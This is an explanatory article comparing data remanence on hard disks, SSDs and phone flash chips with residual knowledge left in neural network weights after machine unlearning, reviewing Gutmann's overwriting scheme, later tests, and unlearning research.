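# Data remanence in storage media and residual knowledge in neural network weights

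## What it means to erase data from a disk or knowledge from a model

Data remanence is the physical trace of data that stays on a storage medium after an attempt to erase it. Security specialists have worried about it since about 1960, because organizations sell, return and throw away equipment that once held secrets. A comparable problem has developed in machine learning since about 2016. A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and image generators, learns information from its training material, and some of that information should not be there, such as a private person's phone number or a working knowledge of how to make a toxin. Developers then try to remove it from the trained model. Residual knowledge is whatever someone can still extract afterwards that a model trained without the unwanted material would lack.

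### Deleting, overwriting and what stays behind

A disk stores a file's contents in blocks and keeps a separate entry with the file's name and the location of its blocks. The ordinary delete command removes that entry, or marks it as unused, and frees the blocks for reuse. The contents stay in the blocks until the computer writes something else there, which may happen a minute later or never. Overwriting replaces the contents themselves by writing new values, such as zeros, into the blocks.

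Many people have mistaken deleting data for erasing it. Simson Garfinkel and Abhi Shelat, two MIT graduate students, spent two years buying 158 used hard drives in secondhand shops and on eBay. CBS News' *Haunted By Ghosts Of Hard Drives Past* reported that of the 129 that worked, 69 still held recoverable files and 49 held significant personal information, including 5,000 credit card numbers and a year of transactions from a cash machine in Illinois. Only 12 drives had zeros in every sector, according to Dr. Dobb's. Other owners had reformatted the drive or deleted their documents, and presumably thought that was enough.

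*A Guide to Understanding Data Remanence in Automated Information Systems* (Goldston, 1991) defines data remanence as "the residual physical representation of data that has been in some way erased". The National Computer Security Center, part of the US National Security Agency, published the guide for staff who handled classified media. According to the guide, removing the pointers to a file generally leaves its contents recoverable with ordinary diagnostic software, but a single overwrite prevents this kind of recovery.

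The definition covers residual magnetism as well as untouched blocks. A magnetic medium stores data in the alignment of tiny regions called magnetic domains. Degaussing exposes the medium to a strong magnetic field that scrambles this alignment, but some domains keep their old direction, and a laboratory might reconstruct the data if enough of them do. The Defense Department therefore required a degausser to cut a worst-case test signal to one billionth of its original strength, a level at which some signal remains but reconstruction should fail. Current US guidance takes a similar approach. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines sanitization as making access to the target data infeasible "for a given level of effort" and offers three methods: clear, purge and destroy.

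### How a fact gets into the weights

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, called neurons, connected by numbers called weights. Unlike a disk, it has no blocks or index. Training adjusts the weights, which determine the network's behavior. *Machine Unlearning* (2019) describes the simplest form of training, which uses one example at a time. Software picks an example from the dataset, and the network makes a prediction. A loss function measures how far the prediction is from the right answer. An algorithm called backpropagation then traces the error back through the layers to calculate a small correction to each weight.

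*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a language model whose training text contains the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567". A language model trains by predicting the next piece of text. Given the words up to "is", it at first spreads probability over many continuations, and each pass over the sentence shifts the weights slightly so that the right digits become more probable. If the sentence appears often enough, a user who types its opening words may get the number back. Developers could also add the number later by fine-tuning, which continues the same procedure on an already trained model, usually with a smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples.

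The corrections for Susan changed a great many weights, which also serve other names, other numbers and English grammar, so nobody can open the file of weights and find a row for her. Bogen and colleagues cite researchers who claim to locate particular pieces of knowledge inside a network, but they hold that no method can cleanly pick out one training example in the weights and delete it. *DeepObliviate* (2021) points out that training data go through complicated and partly random transformations before they shape a model, so even measuring the effect of one record is hard.

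### Unlearning and the retrained reference model

The obvious remedy is to remove Susan's sentence from the training data and retrain the model from scratch. For a large model, that takes an enormous amount of computation, and thousands of people may make such requests. Unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen data, or a chosen body of knowledge, from a trained model without fully retraining it. Much of the early interest came from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased, although how far that right applies to trained models is still disputed. Bogen and colleagues counted 810 papers on unlearning by early December 2024, more than half of them from that year.

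Work on unlearning divides the training data $S$ in two. The forget set $S_f$ holds the data whose influence should go, and the retain set $S_r$ holds everything else. Write $A$ for the training procedure and $M$ for the unlearning method. The goal, in the notation of Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, is then

$$M(A(S), S, S_f) \approx A(S_r).$$

A model after unlearning is compared with a reference model that developers train from scratch on the retain set alone. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. Comparing the weights of two individual models therefore can't show whether unlearning worked. Instead, the range of models that unlearning tends to produce, and how often it produces them, must match those of retraining. The formal guarantees of unlearning define this condition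 exactly.

Erasure is easier to check on a disk than in a model. An auditor can read back an overwritten disk's sectors, at least those the interface can reach, and see whether they hold zeros. A model has no blank state that could be checked this way and still leave the model working. The nearest equivalent, which Hsu and colleagues mention, is adding random noise to all the weights. Enough noise makes the model independent of its training data, including the forget set, but also makes it useless. Erasing everything is therefore about as easy for a model as for a disk, and unlearning is hard because the model must keep what it learned from the retain set.

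### Records, facts and abilities

A removal request may target a training record, a fact or an ability. A training record is a particular item in the dataset, such as a web page that includes Susan's phone number. A fact is harder to trace to particular items, because it may appear on forty pages or on none. Bogen and colleagues imagine one text in which Carlos is going to Susan's house for a party on Thursday and another in which Susan lives in Philadelphia. A model can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday, even though that fact appears in no document. An ability, such as synthesizing a toxic molecule, is even harder to trace, since it may draw on a great deal of text in which hardly any single item would look suspicious. Bogen and colleagues make a similar division into observed information, latent information and higher-order concepts, but concede that they cannot say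 exactly where latent information becomes complex enough to count as a concept.

The retrained reference model works well for removing a record. The developer leaves out a given list of items, and training produces a model that those items never influenced. To remove a fact, someone has to judge which items belong on the list. If a third document stated that Carlos would be in Philadelphia, a developer could delete it and retrain, but the new model might still infer the answer from the other two. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as another example. A developer could leave out every copyrighted picture of the character found in a search and still keep photographs of people in Halloween costumes. Leaving out comic books, spiders and the colors red and blue as well would remove a great deal that nobody wanted to lose. The image generator CommonCanvas trained on no unlicensed, copyrighted pictures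 of Mickey Mouse, only on personal photographs in which the character appeared, yet it can produce Mickey Mouse on request.

When the goal is to remove a whole ability, comparing an unlearned model with a retrained one can be misleading. Suppose a developer retrains without any papers on designing viruses, and the new model pieces the skill together from ordinary biology. An unlearned model that matched it would count as a complete success but would be about as dangerous as before. Anyone concerned about the danger wants the ability gone whatever its source, and has to test for the ability itself. This is a good reason to put "gold standard", the field's usual name for retraining, in quotation marks, as Bogen and colleagues do.

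Many unlearning methods are not designed to reproduce the reference model. Bogen and colleagues distinguish removal, which concerns the data that shaped the weights, from suppression, which concerns the model's output, and find that most unlearning methods for generative models suppress. A forum post, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, offers a reason why abilities in particular tend to survive. A network compresses its training experience into whatever form helps prediction, so an ability ends up spread across the weights, and a method that barely changes the weights can only alter behavior. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and the writer presents it as a loose way of thinking. Still, a suppressed model somewhat resembles a disk after an ordinary delete, in that the usual route to the content is gone but the content may remain. The comparison is limited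 because a forensic examiner knows what an intact block looks like on a disk but has no equally clear picture of an intact fact in a set of weights.

The reference model also provides the baseline for measuring residual knowledge. If a model that never saw Susan's page would guess her area code from her address, then a correct area code from the unlearned model is not evidence that it retained anything from the page. Only information beyond that baseline counts as residual knowledge. Hsu and colleagues use the term more narrowly, for an effect in image classifiers. They alter the images in the forget set very slightly and look for cases where the unlearned model still classifies the altered image correctly and the retrained one does not. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, more than 7% of the forget set showed this effect under changes too small for a person to notice.

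### What the recovering party can reach, and what counts as recovery

Disputes over whether an erasure worked are often about what the person attempting recovery can access. Goldston distinguished a keyboard attack, which scavenges for data through the system's own software, from a laboratory attack, which uses instruments to examine the medium itself. In *SoK*, a survey of secure deletion, Reardon, Basin and Capkun divide the subject more finely, sorting deletion methods by the layer at which they act, from the user's application down to the device driver. They warn that a method's properties can differ greatly from one layer to another.

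For a model, the ordinary interface is the prompt, and the medium is the file of weights. The operator can filter what a user types and what the model answers, but whoever holds the file can discard those filters, examine the network's internal activity, train it further or change the weights directly. If a developer publishes the weights, anyone with a suitable computer can do this, and it is much easier than a laboratory attack on a disk. The same unlearned model may therefore be safe enough behind a company's chat window but unsafe as a download.

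What counts as recovery matters just as much. The most obvious kind is getting the content back, by reading a letter off the disk or making a model recite the phone number. For models, researchers call this extraction. But sometimes merely confirming that something was there does harm. Programs that wipe a disk's free space often leave file names behind, and a name like "biopsy results" reveals a good deal even when every byte of the file is gone. The equivalent for models is membership inference, in which an attacker who already has a record tests whether it was part of the training data. *Unforgettable, that's what you are*, a PyCon DE talk on unlearning, points out that this is possible with or without access to the weights. If the training data came from a cancer clinic, a positive result discloses a diagnosis even though the attacker has extracted no text.

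### Ordinary remanence in AI systems, and earlier comparisons

Weights are also ordinary data stored in files, so disk forensics applies to a deleted copy of a model on a discarded drive as it does to any other file. Data can also leak through memory. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (2024) showed that on some Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination graphics processors, one program could read what another had left in the chip's local memory. On an AMD card, about 181 MB leaked per query, which was enough to reconstruct a chatbot's answers to another user. Programmers could close the leak by writing zeros to that memory after use, but this would not change what the model's weights contain.

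Researchers on unlearning have borrowed more of the vocabulary of data erasure than its findings. *DeepObliviate* has "data residual memory" in its subtitle. *Hard to Forget* (2021) uses the word "sanitized" for a model after unlearning, and treats erasing a user's raw data and removing its influence from trained models as separate tasks. The literature seems to lack a systematic comparison with data remanence. Bogen and colleagues come nearest, arguing that deleting information from a model is unlike deleting it from a database, where an administrator can find the entry and remove it. They are right that the two differ, but deletion from a database is less complete than this contrast suggests, because the removed entry may stay on the underlying disk for years.

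## Overwritten hard disks: the 1996 warning and the later tests

After one overwrite, ordinary recovery software can't retrieve a file, because the drive returns only the new values. Specialists disagreed for years about whether a laboratory could still read the old ones. In his 1996 paper *Secure Deletion of Data from Magnetic and Solid-State Memory*, Peter Gutmann argued that it could, and proposed a sequence of 35 overwrites to make recovery harder. The number 35 became famous and remained so after the drives he had designed the sequence for went out of use. Later tests give little reason to think that anyone can recover a whole file after one overwrite, though they are weaker evidence that an examiner can learn nothing at all.

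### How an old bit could show through a new one

A hard disk stores data along circular tracks. The write head does not realign every magnetic domain it passes over, because its position, the strength of its field and the sensitivity of the surface all vary a little from one pass to the next. According to Gutmann, a one written over a zero therefore gives a signal of about 0.95, and a one written over another one gives about 1.05. The drive's electronics treat both as a one.

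If $s$ is $+1$ for a one and $-1$ for a zero, these figures amount to

$$r = s_{\text{new}} + 0.05\,s_{\text{old}},$$

where $r$ is the signal that the head picks up. To get the old bit, an examiner records $r$ with a good sampling oscilloscope, calculates the clean signal that the new data should have produced, and subtracts it. The remainder is $0.05\,s_{\text{old}}$, and its sign gives the old bit. This works only if nothing else disturbs the signal by much more than 0.05. Gutmann thought that one or two earlier layers were not too hard to recover in this way, but already made an exception for the newest drives. They used partial-response maximum-likelihood (PRML) recording, in which the pulses from neighboring bits overlap and the electronics work out the likeliest sequence. A simple oscilloscope could no longer recover the old data from these.

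Old data could also survive at the edges of a track. The head never returns to exactly the same line, so a new track written slightly to one side leaves a thin strip of the old one. The read head averages over the whole width of the track, and the strip adds only a little noise. A magnetic force microscope can examine the strip by itself. It moves a sharp magnetic tip across the surface and measures the force on the tip at each point. Gutmann cites an experiment in which researchers erased a pattern with about ten times the usual write current. The read head could no longer detect the pattern, but the microscope could.

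Several thousand microscopes of this general type were in use, and an enthusiast could build one for about $1,400. A fairly inexperienced user could get a first image in about five minutes. Gutmann concluded that each track contains "an image of everything ever written to it", with each earlier layer fainter, and that intelligence agencies had a lot of practice reading such images.

### Why there were 35 passes

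Repeated overwriting should flip more of the magnetic domains that resist reversal. Gutmann wanted the field to alternate as slowly as possible, because fast alternation affects only the top of the magnetic layer. But a disk-wiping program cannot choose the field directly, because the drive encodes all data before writing it, and the same bytes produce different magnetic patterns under different codes.

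The codes control the spacing of transitions, the places where the magnetization reverses. If transitions are too close together, they blur into one another, and if they are too far apart, the drive can't tell how many bits have passed. The oldest code still in use in 1996, modified frequency modulation, puts a clock bit between every two data bits and sets it to one only if both neighbors are zeros. A run of zeros or a run of ones therefore produces a transition every two time steps, while alternating ones and zeros produce one every four. Overwriting such a disk with zeros thus uses twice the frequency of overwriting it with alternating ones and zeros and, by Gutmann's reasoning, reaches less deeply into the surface.

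Newer drives used codes called (1,7) and (2,7), named for the fewest and most zeros allowed between two ones. At least half a dozen variants of the (1,7) code existed, and a wiping program could not detect which one a drive used. Gutmann reasoned that the slowest steady signal in any of them repeats every six encoded bits, which correspond to four bits of data. There are only 16 patterns of four bits, so the program can write them all. Modified frequency modulation required three more patterns and the (2,7) code another three, which made 22. Gutmann repeated five of these for the oldest disks, which were the least dense and the easiest to examine. This made 27 fixed passes, and he added four passes of random data at the start and four at the end, for a total of 35. The program also shuffles the fixed passes so that an examiner can't easily predict each one and subtract it.

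No disk needs all 35 passes, because no disk uses all the encodings they target. For PRML drives, the 1996 paper recommended only random data. Many readers missed this. In a message to a cryptography mailing list, Gutmann (2009) quoted an epilogue that had accompanied the paper for at least ten years, in which he complained that people treated the sequence as "a kind of voodoo incantation to banish evil spirits" rather than the result of a technical analysis. He added that a few random passes were the best anyone could do on a modern drive.

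In the epilogue, Gutmann also withdrew much of his warning. He wrote that recent drives would probably yield nothing, "except perhaps a single level" of old data, and that even if traces of a sensitive 10 kilobytes survived, an adversary would have almost no chance of finding them among 80 gigabytes of other traces. But a surviving index entry may show exactly where the file was, which weakens this last argument. In a later addition, reproduced in KillDisk's *The Gutmann method or do you really need to overwrite your drive* (2019), Gutmann pointed out that the paper offered a way to delete data, not a way to recover them. The makers of KillDisk, an erasure program, call the 35-pass method obsolete but still include it.

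### Data held for longer are harder to erase

Data also becomes harder to erase the longer a medium has held it. Gutmann cites measurements on magnetic tape, where some types become harder to erase after holding the same pattern for a long time or being stored in a warm place. On disks, researchers measured a drop in erasability of several decibels; three decibels is a factor of two in signal power. The age of the disk itself doesn't matter, so a file saved this morning is as easy to erase from a five-year-old disk as from a new one.

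The same effect in memory chips requires a different method of erasure. Dynamic memory, the main memory of most computers, stores each bit as an electric charge across a thin layer of oxide. The electric field slowly changes the oxide, so a cell that has held one value for hours responds slightly differently to a test voltage, even after the charge has gone. From tests on such cells, Gutmann judged that a detectable trace is unlikely after a value has been held for one second, likely after one minute, and certain after ten minutes. In static memory, which is faster, a cell that has long held one value tends to return to it when the power comes back on.

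Rapidly overwriting such a cell many times achieves little, because a few microseconds of the opposite value barely affect the oxide. The cell has to hold the opposite value for a long time. For an encryption key, which may sit in the same place for weeks, Gutmann suggested instead that the program keep inverting the bits so that no cell holds either value for long. The timings apply to chips of the mid-1990s and may not hold for current ones.

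### What the cited experiments had recovered

Daniel Feenberg of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) spent an afternoon in a Harvard library looking up Gutmann's references. In his NBER memo *Can Intelligence Agencies Read Overwritten Data?* (2003), he reports that none of them described recovering anyone's actual data. Two contained photographs of overwritten bits, six in one and eight in the other. One photograph showed only the changes from one to zero, and in the other, one change was ambiguous. The researchers had wanted to improve disk heads and regarded visible remnants as a sign of poor design. One of the two papers, *Magnetic force scanning tunneling microscope imaging of overwritten data* (Gomez, Burke and colleagues, 1992), notes that the extent of erasure depends on the write current, the recording density and the magnetic material, among other things. A remnant on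 one disk is therefore poor evidence about another. In the memo's first version, Feenberg adds that the experimenters always knew what the new data were, which the subtraction method requires.

Feenberg's other arguments vary in strength. One is that a microscope cannot show the order in which regions of the disk were magnetized, so data written before the wanted file should interfere as much as data written after it. Feenberg also cites Charles Sobey, a data recovery specialist, who estimated that scanning a single platter with a magnetic force microscope would take more than a year and produce tens of terabytes of images. Another argument is that nobody has recovered any speech sounds from the 18-minute gap in Richard Nixon's Watergate tape, although it was recorded about a million times less densely than a 2003 disk. Some people took the military's habit of destroying drives that held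 secrets as a hint that it knew overwritten data could be recovered. Feenberg's explanation is that a technician can smash a drive correctly, and an inspector can see the result, without knowing anything about computers.

Feenberg ends the memo by calling Gutmann's claim an urban legend. This is fair as a criticism of the published evidence. A search of the open literature can't show what intelligence agencies do in secret, but Gutmann cited no source for their expertise, and the later articles Feenberg found repeating the claim cited only Gutmann.

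That verdict is too dismissive of the physics, though, because researchers at the University of Maryland have produced good evidence that old data can survive at the edge of a track. They used a spin-stand, a test bench that rotates a platter under a disk head and moves the head sideways in steps of a few nanometers to build up an image line by line. For *Spin-stand imaging of overwritten data and its comparison with magnetic force microscopy* (2001), Mayergoyz, Tse and colleagues wrote the repeating pattern 11110110 and then wrote 11111001 over it with the head slightly out of line. They could image the result at shifts from 0.3 down to 0.07 micrometers, the smallest being about 6% of the 1.1-micrometer track width. At 0.15 micrometers, the remnants were barely visible under the magnetic force microscope but clear on the spin-stand.

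In *Processing of Ex-Situ Acquired Signals from Magnetic Disks*, a dissertation from the same group, McAvoy (2008) did a similar experiment on a platter from a commercial drive that used perpendicular recording, in which the magnetization points up or down instead of lying along the surface. With a shift of about 50 nanometers, the edge of the older pattern was still readable. A spin-stand works far faster than a microscope, so Sobey's year per platter is no longer much of an obstacle.

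Neither experiment recovered a file. The patterns were known and repeated every eight bits, McAvoy wrote them on a specially prepared blank area, and the experimenters misaligned the head on purpose. The experiments don't show how often a drive in normal use misses by that much, and such misses have become less of a concern as tracks have shrunk. The densest drives in Gutmann's 1996 paper had 6,700 tracks per inch, or one every 3.8 micrometers. Lantz (2024), in *Future of Tape*, a set of IBM slides, gives the size of a bit on a 2023 hard disk as about 49 by 10 nanometers, less than a thousandth of the area of a bit in 1996. On such a disk, McAvoy's shift of 50 nanometers would put the head on the neighboring track, so a drive that regularly missed by that much would destroy its own data.

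### The 2008 test

Craig Wright, Dave Kleiman and Shyaam Sundhar (2008) tried to settle the question by experiment in *Overwriting Hard Drive Data*. They tested 17 models of hard drive, from an old one-gigabyte Quantum to drives made in 2006. Some drives were unused and others were freshly formatted. The researchers simulated used drives in a third group by writing random data 32 times and then zeros.

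According to Wright's summary for the security-training organization SANS, the researchers wrote a small file in one of five patterns (all zeros, all ones, 01010101, 00110011 or 00001111) and then overwrote it with another of the five. They read the surface with a magnetic force microscope and calculated which earlier value was more likely for each bit. Five repetitions gave 76,800 data points. The researchers knew where the file had been and what it had contained, advantages that a forensic examiner would lack.

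On an old, unused drive they identified 92% of the earlier bits correctly. The rate fell to 56% on a used drive, and on a 2006 model it was close to the 50% expected from guessing. The earlier bits were hard to identify because a 1 written over a 0 gave almost the same spread of signal strengths as a 1 written over a 1. Some of the weakest signals came from 1s written over 1s, where Gutmann's figures predict the strongest.

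The fall from 92% to 56% also fits Feenberg's view of older data better than Gutmann's picture of steadily fading layers. If the disturbances follow a bell curve, a 92% success rate means they are typically about 0.7 times as large as the trace of the old bit, and a 56% rate means about 6.6 times as large. If each earlier layer shrank to a twentieth of the next, as the equation above suggests, the 33 writes that aged the drive should have added almost nothing to the disturbances, but they apparently added a great deal.

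The 2008 paper estimates the chance of recovering a file by multiplying the chances of recovering each bit. Wright treats the errors as independent "for all practical purposes", so at a rate of 0.56 per bit, the chance of getting eight bits right is $0.56^8$, or about 1%. Even at a rate of 0.92, the chance of getting 1,024 bits right is below one in $10^{37}$. In a follow-up published by SANS, *what happens when you overwrite data*, Wright argues that each further guess compounds the error until the recovered data are worthless. In a comment on the experiment added to the NBER memo, Feenberg agreed that a few words in thousands might be correct but that most of the apparent words would be spurious.

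### Recognizing a file without recovering it

The multiplication gives the chance that every single bit is right, which is a very strict standard. A letter in which one bit in twelve is wrong may still be legible. A better measure is the amount of information that a noisy reading carries about each original bit. For a success rate $p$, with errors equally likely in both directions, information theory puts the upper limit, called the channel capacity, at

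$$C = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

This and the calculations that follow are not in the 2008 paper. At $p = 0.92$ the capacity is 0.60 bits per stored bit, or 4.8 bits for an eight-bit letter. Claude Shannon estimated that an English letter carries only about one bit of information, because the surrounding letters make it predictable. Software with a statistical model of English could therefore probably correct most of a text from the old, unused drive, although multiplying the odds for each bit makes this look hopeless. At $p = 0.56$ the capacity is only 0.01 bits per stored bit, or 0.08 bits per letter. No method can restore ordinary text from so little information, and the drive's own error-correcting codes would not help, because they repair only small numbers of misread bits. Wright and colleagues therefore reached the right conclusion about recovering text from used drives,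 even though their standard was too strict.

An investigator may only want to know whether a particular file was once on this part of the disk, which is easier than recovering the file. Suppose the investigator has a copy of the file, which is one kilobyte (8,192 bits), and compares it with the noisy reading bit by bit. If the file was there, about 56% of the bits should match, or 4,588. An unrelated file should match at 50%, or 4,096 bits, with a standard deviation of about 45. The two averages are therefore about 11 standard deviations apart. With a cutoff halfway between them, the investigator would wrongly accept an unrelated file about three times in a hundred million. A search through a million candidate files would have about a 3% chance of producing a false match.

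For a file of $n$ bits, the separation in standard deviations is

$$z = 2\,(p - 0.5)\sqrt{n}.$$

A longer file is easier to recognize but harder to reproduce, because the chance of a perfect copy shrinks with every bit. The table compares the two tasks. The rate of 0.51 is only an example of a result near chance.

| Bits read correctly | Chance that a whole byte is right | Information per stored bit | Separation for a known one-kilobyte file |
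|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 51% | 0.60 | 76 standard deviations |
| 0.56 | 1% | 0.01 | 11 standard deviations |
| 0.51 | 0.5% | 0.0003 | 1.8 standard deviations |
| 0.50 | 0.4% | 0 | 0 |

If each bit is recovered correctly with probability 0.51, a one-kilobyte file does not stand out from chance, but a 100-kilobyte file does, by 18 standard deviations. A result "close to chance" is therefore safer for someone who fears that a stranger will read a letter than for someone who fears that an investigator will recognize a leaked report. Extraction and membership inference differ in the same way for a trained model.

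All this assumes that the rate of 0.56 is real, which there is some reason to doubt. One of the five patterns was all ones, so a method that detected nothing but answered "one" 56% of the time would score 56% on it. The SANS summary also reports a rate of only 36% for some overwrite patterns, which it describes as worse than tossing a coin. If that rate is reliable, an examiner could reverse every guess and be right 64% of the time. Either these patterns left more information behind than the ones that scored 56%, or the method had a bias unrelated to the old data. Separate error rates for old zeros and old ones would distinguish these explanations.

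The calculation also uses Wright's assumption that errors are independent. If errors came in clumps of ten, the 8,192 bits would count as only about 819 independent ones, and the separation would fall from 11 standard deviations to 3.4. The investigator would also have to know exactly where the file began and what it looked like on the platter after the drive had scrambled and encoded it. The data-recovery firm Kaleron objects in *Throwing Gutmann's algorithm into the trash* that a recorded one is a transition, not a level of magnetization, so writing a one over a one has no clear physical meaning unless both transitions fall in the same place. A serious attempt would have to compare the positions of transitions, which would be laborious but perhaps not impossible, since McAvoy worked out methods for identifying and reversing the codes of commercial drives. Scrambling would help the investigator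 a little, because it breaks up the long runs of zeros that make unrelated files resemble each other.

### Failures that need no microscope

Some of Gutmann's more ordinary warnings have held up better than the 35 passes. When a sector of a hard disk goes bad, the drive substitutes a spare one. The old sector keeps its contents, but ordinary write commands no longer reach it, so extra passes don't overwrite it. A drive with a write cache may hold all the passes in memory and write only the last to the platter. Some drives responded to a format command by only testing whether they could read the disk, or by doing nothing. At least one popular model had a bug that made it ignore every write that a program had asked it to make without using the cache. In these cases the old data stay on the platter at full strength. Feenberg, though scornful about recovering data with microscopes, accepted that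 copies of deleted files can remain in swap files, temporary directories and remapped blocks.

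## Solid-state drives: copies that overwriting does not reach

A hard disk redirects data to a spare sector only when the old sector goes bad, so nearly every overwrite replaces the old data. A solid-state drive (SSD), which stores data in flash memory chips, puts almost every write in a new place. Both kinds of drive accept the same read and write commands, so erasure programs designed for hard disks run on an SSD with no sign of a problem, though they may leave most of a file on the chips.

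### Why a new write goes to a new place

A flash cell stores a bit as trapped electric charge. An empty cell reads as 1 and a charged cell as 0. The drive writes one page at a time, usually a few thousand bytes. Writing can only add charge, which turns 1s into 0s. To turn a 0 back into a 1, the drive has to erase a whole block, which in the drives of 2011 meant 64 to 256 pages. Changing one page in place would mean copying the rest of the block elsewhere and erasing the whole block. This is slow and wears out the cells, which survive only a limited number of erasures.

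The drive's controller avoids the problem with a flash translation layer, firmware that maps the logical addresses the computer uses to physical pages on the chips. When the computer writes to an address, the controller puts the new data on an empty page, maps the address to that page and marks the old page as stale. Later, it copies the pages still in use out of a block and erases the block (garbage collection). It also spreads erasures evenly over the chips (wear leveling). These operations require spare space, so an SSD contains more flash than its advertised capacity.

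Suppose a drive has four physical pages and three logical addresses, A, B and C, that the computer can use. For simplicity, assume the drive can erase each page separately. To get rid of a letter stored at address A, the owner overwrites that address twice with zeros.

| | A leads to | Page 1 | Page 2 (address B) | Page 3 (address C) | Page 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | page 1 | letter | photo | song | empty |
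| After one overwrite | page 4 | letter (stale) | photo | song | zeros |
| After two overwrites | page 1 | zeros | photo | song | zeros (stale) |

After one overwrite, reading address A returns zeros, but the letter is still on page 1. No address leads to that page, so the computer cannot read or overwrite it. The second overwrite destroys the letter only because the drive has run out of empty pages and has to erase page 1 to make room. If there were a fifth page, the new zeros could go there and the letter would survive.

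### Reading the chips themselves

*Reliably Erasing Data From Flash-Based Solid State Drives* (Wei, Grupp and colleagues, 2011) measured how much data survives in this way. The researchers collected 12 drives, including three USB devices, and the drives they tested had 6% to 25% more flash than advertised. Garbage collection also leaves old copies behind when it moves data. After writing 1,000 small files to one SSD, the researchers found up to 16 stale copies of some of the files.

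For the erasure tests, the researchers filled each drive several times with an easily recognizable pattern, called a fingerprint, so that it would also reach the spare area. Each 88-byte fingerprint included a serial number, the logical address and a checksum, and it appeared five times in every 512-byte sector. They then erased the drive, took it apart and read each flash chip through its own pins, bypassing the controller. Some drives had put alternate bytes on different chips or inverted the data, but the regular pattern made the pieces easy to find and reassemble. The reading equipment cost $1,000 to build, and the researchers thought a simpler version would cost about $200. This attack needs much more modest equipment than the magnetic microscopy people had feared would be used on hard disks.

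Most modern drives have a built-in command that tells the firmware to erase everything. Eight of the 12 drives reported supporting one, and it worked reliably on four. Two others had a bug that made the command erase only the first address unless the firmware had recently been reset, though both correctly reported the failure. Another drive encrypted its contents and "erased" them in less than a second by deleting the key, but the researchers could not check whether the key was really gone. The last, drive B, reported success while all its data remained. Its file system still mounted, so an ordinary computer would have been enough to expose this failure.

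The same paper describes three of the four successful drives as encrypting, and a fingerprint search can't recognize encrypted data. These three probably counted as successes because their chips were visibly blank. *SAFE*, a companion report (Swanson and Wei, 2011), gives erase times of between 7 and 56 seconds for them, which suggests that the drives physically erased their flash instead of just deleting a key.

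### Overwriting a drive and overwriting a file

Overwriting all the logical addresses worked fairly well. Two passes were enough for most of the eight drives that did not encrypt. This makes sense if the controller uses its pages in rotation. One pass writes only the advertised capacity and may miss the spare pages, but two passes write more than all the flash can hold. Not every controller is so regular. Drive A still held about a gigabyte of old data, 1% of the total, after 20 passes. On drive C, a commercial program that made four passes to a US military standard left a single fingerprint when the earlier data had been written in random order.

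Erasing individual files failed badly. The researchers applied published overwriting procedures and commercial software to one-gigabyte files, each with its own fingerprint. None of the methods removed everything in all cases. A selection of the results shows how much they varied:

| Method | File contents left on SSDs | Left on a USB drive |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary delete | 4.3–91.3% | 99.4% |
| Gutmann's 35 passes | 0.8–4.3% | 71.7% |
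| US Defense Department, seven passes | 0.01–4.1% | 0–8.9% |
| Pseudorandom data | 6.2–75.7% | 1.1% |
| Mac OS X secure empty trash | 67.0% | 9.8% |

Wei and colleagues give the range of data left on SSDs as 4% to 75%, although some runs left much less. Most of the figures are lower bounds because the researchers tried several methods on each drive to save drives, and a later method could destroy data that an earlier one had missed. Gutmann's procedure did this so often that they had to test it on a separate drive.

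Gutmann's 35 passes probably did well on SSDs because of the amount of data they write, not because of his patterns. For a one-gigabyte file they write 35 gigabytes, more than the smallest SSDs in the study could hold, so the controller had to reuse many stale pages. But the amount of writing can't fully explain the results. In another test, the researchers deleted small files from drive C and overwrote its 19.8 gigabytes of free space 100 times. They still recovered 79% of the deleted data, even though overwriting the whole drive twice had cleared it. They attribute such failures in general to the complexity of the translation layer, but that doesn't explain why overwriting the whole drive worked better than overwriting its free space.

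Degaussing did no better. The researchers put seven flash chips through a degausser that the US National Security Agency had evaluated for hard disks, and all the data survived. This was unsurprising because flash does not store data magnetically, but the researchers had thought the field might induce electric currents that would destroy the chips.

Overwriting worked well on hard disks because writing to an address again changes the same physical location, an assumption that users of the software didn't need to think about. SSDs kept the addresses but no longer tied each one to a fixed location. A user who checked an overwritten file by reading its old addresses would therefore find the new data on either kind of drive. Any old data left on the SSD would be visible only by reading its memory chips directly.

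Reading the chips can also leave doubt about whether the data was erased. In *Challenges in Reliably Sanitizing Solid State Disks*, Wei and Swanson describe writing their fingerprint to a storage device and sending the device to the US Coast Guard for erasure. When it came back, 99% was blank and the rest contained patterns that might have been an encrypted form of the fingerprint. The manufacturer's engineers had to write a report explaining that the patterns were firmware and the drive's own records. Wei and Swanson wanted drives to delete the encryption key, erase every block and then stay blank until someone had inspected the chips.

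### Newer tests on phones and smart speakers

Some later devices failed in much the same way. Fukami (2024), in *Effective Mobile Forensics Through Exploiting the Memory Security*, tested five eMMC chips, which combine flash and a controller in one package and are common in phones. Fukami copied an Android phone's contents onto each chip, then used the erase commands that chip supported on the part holding the user's data. When read through the normal interface, that part contained only zeros on all five chips.

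Fukami used X-rays of the packages to trace the wiring and found contacts that led directly to the flash, bypassing the interface. Fukami then had to correct errors in the raw data, unscramble it and put it back in order. On two of the chips, one from Samsung and one from Toshiba, more than 99% of the 3.4 million sectors of data remained even after Sanitize, a command that should physically remove the data. The other three kept about 0.03%, 0.4% and 3.7%. One of these was an older Samsung chip, so the brand did not indicate whether the erasure had worked. Fukami also left the chips powered on for more than an hour, in case the controllers had delayed the erasure, but nothing changed. Overwriting all the blocks with zeros left less than 0.1% of the old data, so for the two worst chips it was far more effective than the commands intended for secure erasure.

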